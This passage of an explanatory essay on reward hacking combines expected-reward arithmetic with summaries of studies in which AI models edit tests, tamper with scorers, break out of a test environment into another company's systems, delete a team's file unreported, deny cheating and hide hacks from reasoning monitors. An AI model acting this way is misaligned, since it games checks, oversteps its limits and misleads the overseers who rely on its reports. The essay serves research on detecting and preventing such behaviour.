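With B at 3, both racing and circling score above the threshold, and the boat mostly races because the initial policy already favoured racing. As B increases, both the average score and the threshold rise. When B reaches about 3.1, the threshold passes 9.5, the average score for racing, so only circling earns reward. A designer who chose the B with the highest average score would therefore pick the policy that circles most.

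## When cheating is the cheapest way to pass

Developers often train coding models by giving a reward of 1 if the model's program passes every test and 0 otherwise. If G is the number of tests the program passes and τ is the total number of tests, training maximises the success probability, P(G ≥ τ). Once a program passes every test, the model has no further reward to gain. But a program can pass every test without doing what the user asked for, and models have learned to write such programs.

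Researchers call an automatic check of this kind a verifiable reward. Another example is comparing the answer to a maths problem with a known solution. These checks are narrow, so a valid derivation and a guess with invented reasoning earn the same reward if the final answer is right. Yet Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that people often assume verifiable rewards are safe from hacking because a program does the checking.

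### Honest work and cheating compared

Suppose honest work passes with probability p(τ), which falls as the threshold rises. Cheating passes with probability q, but a separate check catches it with probability d and sets the reward to 0. If passing and getting caught are independent, the expected rewards are

honest work: p(τ)

cheating: q(1 − d)

When q is 0.8 and d is 0.2, cheating earns 0.64 on average. Honest work earns more than that when p is 0.9, but less when p is 0.5.

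The threshold matters because it affects the two options differently. Suppose an honest program has a 98 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others:

| Tests that must all pass | Honest work | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | **0.90** | 0.64 |
| 20 | **0.67** | 0.64 |
| 34 | 0.50 | **0.64** |
| 100 | 0.13 | **0.64** |

The reward from cheating stays at 0.64 as tests are added, because an agent that can tamper with five tests can usually tamper with a hundred. From 23 tests onward, cheating earns more reward than honest work. Extra tests can still be worth adding if they make cheating harder, for example because the agent can't see them.

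Honest work earns more than cheating only if the check is good enough:

d > 1 − p/q

When q is 0.8, the check has to catch more than 37.5 percent of cheats if p is 0.5, and more than 87.5 percent if p is 0.1. If the task is impossible, p is 0, and cheating is more likely to pass than honest work unless the check catches every cheat.

This comparison assumes that the agent chooses one approach at the start. Many coding agents see the test results and can try again, so they can work honestly first and cheat only if that fails. The expected reward is then

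p + (1 − p) × q(1 − d)

which is 0.964 when p is 0.9, compared with 0.9 for honest work alone. After an honest failure, stopping is worth nothing and cheating is worth 0.64, so the agent has the same reason to cheat as a losing team has to gamble. A high p makes these situations rarer but doesn't change what pays best when they occur.

Impossible tasks also distort learning. GRPO, the training algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same task, provides no learning signal when every attempt scores 0. If the model passes by cheating in 1 percent of attempts and each group has eight attempts, about 8 percent of groups will include a cheat that passes. In those groups, training reinforces only cheating.

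### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures what models do when p is 0. It takes tasks from two standard coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results from the same input. The prompt told each model to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any pass was a cheat and the ideal score was 0.

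For the software projects, Zhong and colleagues checked that the known correct repair failed the altered tests, and removed the tasks where it passed. This left 349 tasks in each version, plus 103 short problems. Models could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off software tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off short problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that passed the tests without following the instructions. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on the original software tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 percent. This is consistent with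 some agents cheating only after honest attempts fail.

Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. This doesn't contradict the idea that difficulty drives cheating, because none of the altered tasks had an honest solution. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand the project before it can find even a shortcut. In the terms used here, p was 0 throughout, and q was probably higher for the originally easy tasks.

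In a similar case, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models to win against a chess engine that they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the game in 88 percent of its runs and never won by normal play. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36 percent of 123 runs.

Impossible tests also occur by accident. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the checked set of tasks from which Zhong and colleagues built theirs, partly because some of its tests could reject a correct solution. An honest model trained on such tasks fails them however good it is.

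The models in the tests above weren't trained on the impossible tasks, so the tests measured habits from earlier training. They don't show that a model works out p, q and d before it acts. The calculation describes which behaviour training would reward, and a model may carry that behaviour over to tasks where it isn't rewarded.

### Cheating in frontier models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 and other frontier models cheated on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe the methods as increasingly sophisticated and mention a case in which a model interfered with how the scorer measured time.

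A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated one of these tasks with o3. A language model acting as judge found cheating in all ten runs. Stating more clearly what the rules forbade made no difference, but adding a threat of disqualification for cheating reduced the number to three in ten. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, and the project's author calls the effect brittle.

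Later models still cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. That same month, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*). The same Ukrainian news report cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

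The newest results vary widely between models. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and ran each variant five times. The test counted tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA gives 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

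A numerical target can encourage cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent would have passed a check that measured only free space.

The low rates at the top show that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But these rates are averages over many kinds of task, and a model may cheat much more often on tasks where honest work fails. Even a model that cheats in only 0.8 percent of runs has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs.

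### Training can find the shortcut first

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked how cheating develops during training, which evaluations of finished models can't show. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a loophole planted in the prompts. The proxy reward reached almost 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at about 0.5, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to 0 after two. Honest work therefore succeeded about half the time at best, while the loophole worked about 90 percent of the time and no check caught it.

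Deng and colleagues then limited how training could change the model. They first trained it briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they allowed updates only along those directions. With this limit, the true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53. This is a preliminary result with one small model and one kind of loophole, and the method requires clean examples.

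Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied a wider range of loopholes. They turned nine small grid worlds, designed in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement learning, into text games for language models. Several of these worlds have both an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward, which measures the true objective. The prompts listed the possible moves but didn't explain the goal.

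Some models exploited the observed reward without any training in these worlds. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed round the course. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9. Telling it to complete laps raised its score to 22, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction. Misunderstanding the task therefore explained only part of the problem.

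In another environment, a short route crosses a square where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so the risk of punishment evidently did not affect their choice, although the small calculation suggests it would. GPT-5-mini had an observed score of 28 and a hidden score of 13.

Çağatan and Zhao next trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, using GRPO. Before training, these models scored near the minimum on both measures. Training opened a gap between the two:

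| World | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 7B and 14B, trained | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained | 24 | **48** |
| Absent supervisor | 7B, trained (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent supervisor | 14B, trained | about 40 | about 25 |

The 14-billion-parameter runs in these two worlds ended before training had fully converged, so the final gap might have been different.

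In Dumas's boat race, a threshold on observed reward can't reliably separate sailing round the course from going back and forth on one tile. Both would pass a threshold of 20, and the second would fail a threshold of 23 only because it happened to collect slightly fewer points.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to too little exploration. The models could interpret the grid well enough to find a nearby reward immediately, and training reinforced that behaviour before they had tried anything better. Giving more precise credit to individual steps didn't help, and neither did showing the model more of its own history. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for random variation made no difference, and a larger one made the model's output incoherent.

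Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option would not have helped here, because agents tended to find the shortcut first and would have stopped searching there.

In one of the worlds, some models learned to end the episode early, as in the maze with the pit. Each step loses the model a point and entering water ends the episode, so models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. At 14 billion parameters, one run learned to reach the goal, but others did not.

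### Penalties for cheating are proxies too

A designer can make cheating less attractive by charging a penalty c whenever the check catches it. Cheating then earns

q(1 − d) − cd

With q at 0.8 and d at 0.2, any penalty c above 3.2 makes cheating worse than failing honestly. But the agent can also avoid the penalty by becoming harder to catch. If d drops to 0.05 while c stays at 3.2, cheating earns 0.6, nearly as much as it did without a penalty.

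Google found a similar effect when it analysed a small training run to see what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run did not belong to any production model.

Over the course of training, open discussion of hacking fell by 61 percent, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start became 126:

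| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

On this estimate, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Most of the drop in hacking-related terms would then come from the model writing less about each hack rather than hacking less.

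In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from grading, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence about what caused the 26 percent rise, which might have happened anyway with ordinary training on a hackable reward.

A constrained agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a designer measures hacking by these terms and requires them to fall by half. The model in Google's run would have met that limit, and a Lagrange multiplier enforcing it would have started to fall while actual hacking increased. This could happen because the limit applies to the measurement, and training can change how the measurement relates to the behaviour.

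Written reasoning can still be useful for detecting cheating when training puts no pressure on it. METR (2025) gave models clues to the answer and found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice the clue's use. The figures from Google's run are a reason to avoid such pressure. Asking a model directly is less reliable, as the UK tests showed.

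A model can also get a good safety score by accident. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, a safe agent doesn't avoid a square that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score there because it mistook the square for an item to collect. It would have passed a threshold on that score, even though the score wasn't evidence that it would let people switch it off.

### Remedies and their tests

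The simplest remedy is to make sure that honest work can pass, by removing broken tests and using the usual methods for finding a feasible threshold. In the small calculation, this raises p and makes cheating after a failure less common. None of the experiments above compared easy and demanding thresholds that were both achievable, so they don't show how much this would help. It wouldn't eliminate cheating. Zhong and colleagues checked some of the solutions that a monitor had flagged on ordinary, unaltered tasks, and most were cheats.

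Another remedy is to give credit for reporting failure. Suppose an agent that can't pass earns r for saying so. After an honest failure it can report, for r, or cheat, for q(1 − d), so reporting pays better if

r > q(1 − d)

In the example, the credit r has to be above 0.64, however likely honest work was to succeed. But with a credit that large, trying before reporting failure adds only p(1 − r) to the expected reward, compared with reporting at once. With r at 0.7 and p at 0.5, that is 0.15, so an agent with any reason to save effort might report failure without trying. The designer therefore has to check whether the reports are true.

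Zhong and colleagues gave models the option to report errors in a task, but no reward for doing so. They told models to respond to an error by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human help, and submitting it ended the run immediately. On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. These experiments did not test whether rewarding reports would work during training.

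Instructions can also reduce cheating. On the conflicting short problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of cases under a loose prompt and in 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the same strict wording, o3 still cheated in 33 percent of cases. On the software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 66 percent of the time under looser instructions and 54 percent under strict ones. Instructions are easy to change, but their effect varies so much between models and tasks that it is hard to predict how well they will work on a new task.

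Hiding the tests lowers q directly, because an agent can't edit or imitate tests it can't see. In *ImpossibleBench*, this reduced the cheating rate to nearly zero, but it also reduced performance on the original tasks, since the models lost useful feedback. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored performance and prevented editing. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, and less with models that wrote code to fit them.

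An independent monitor raises d instead. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in records of the agents' work. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the software projects. Sometimes a monitor accepted a model's plausible reason for code that contradicted the instructions. With q at 0.8, cheating has an expected reward of 0.46 if the monitor catches 42 percent of cheats and 0.28 if it catches 65 percent. Honest work is the better choice only if its chance of passing is higher than that. The monitors only examined finished work, so these rates might fall if a developer penalised the model during training for the cheats they caught. The random checks that Wang used to correct the reward for arithmetic answers avoid this problem as long as the model can't predict or influence them.

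Some developers also give partial credit for useful steps, such as finding the faulty file. An agent may collect this credit without finishing the task. In 2025, Sun and colleagues proposed a gated reward, which counts partial credit only once the reward for the main goal passes a threshold. If the main goal is worth 1 point and an agent can earn 3 by repeating intermediate steps, those 3 points don't count until it achieves the goal. They tested the method on software-engineering tasks, mainly as a way to keep long training runs stable.

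The gate protects against farming partial credit, but not against cheating on the main goal. It can even make such cheating more attractive. Suppose p is 0.5 and honest work collects 0.2 points of partial credit, while a cheat skips those steps:

| Reward | Honest work | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal only | 0.50 | **0.64** |
| Partial credit without a gate | **0.70** | 0.64 |
| Partial credit behind a gate | 0.60 | **0.64** |

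Without a gate, an honest attempt that fails still earns partial credit, which is enough in this example to make honest work the better choice. Adding a gate cuts the reward for a failed honest attempt back to zero. A designer therefore has to decide whether the greater risk is an agent that collects partial credit without finishing the task or one that cheats to get through the gate.
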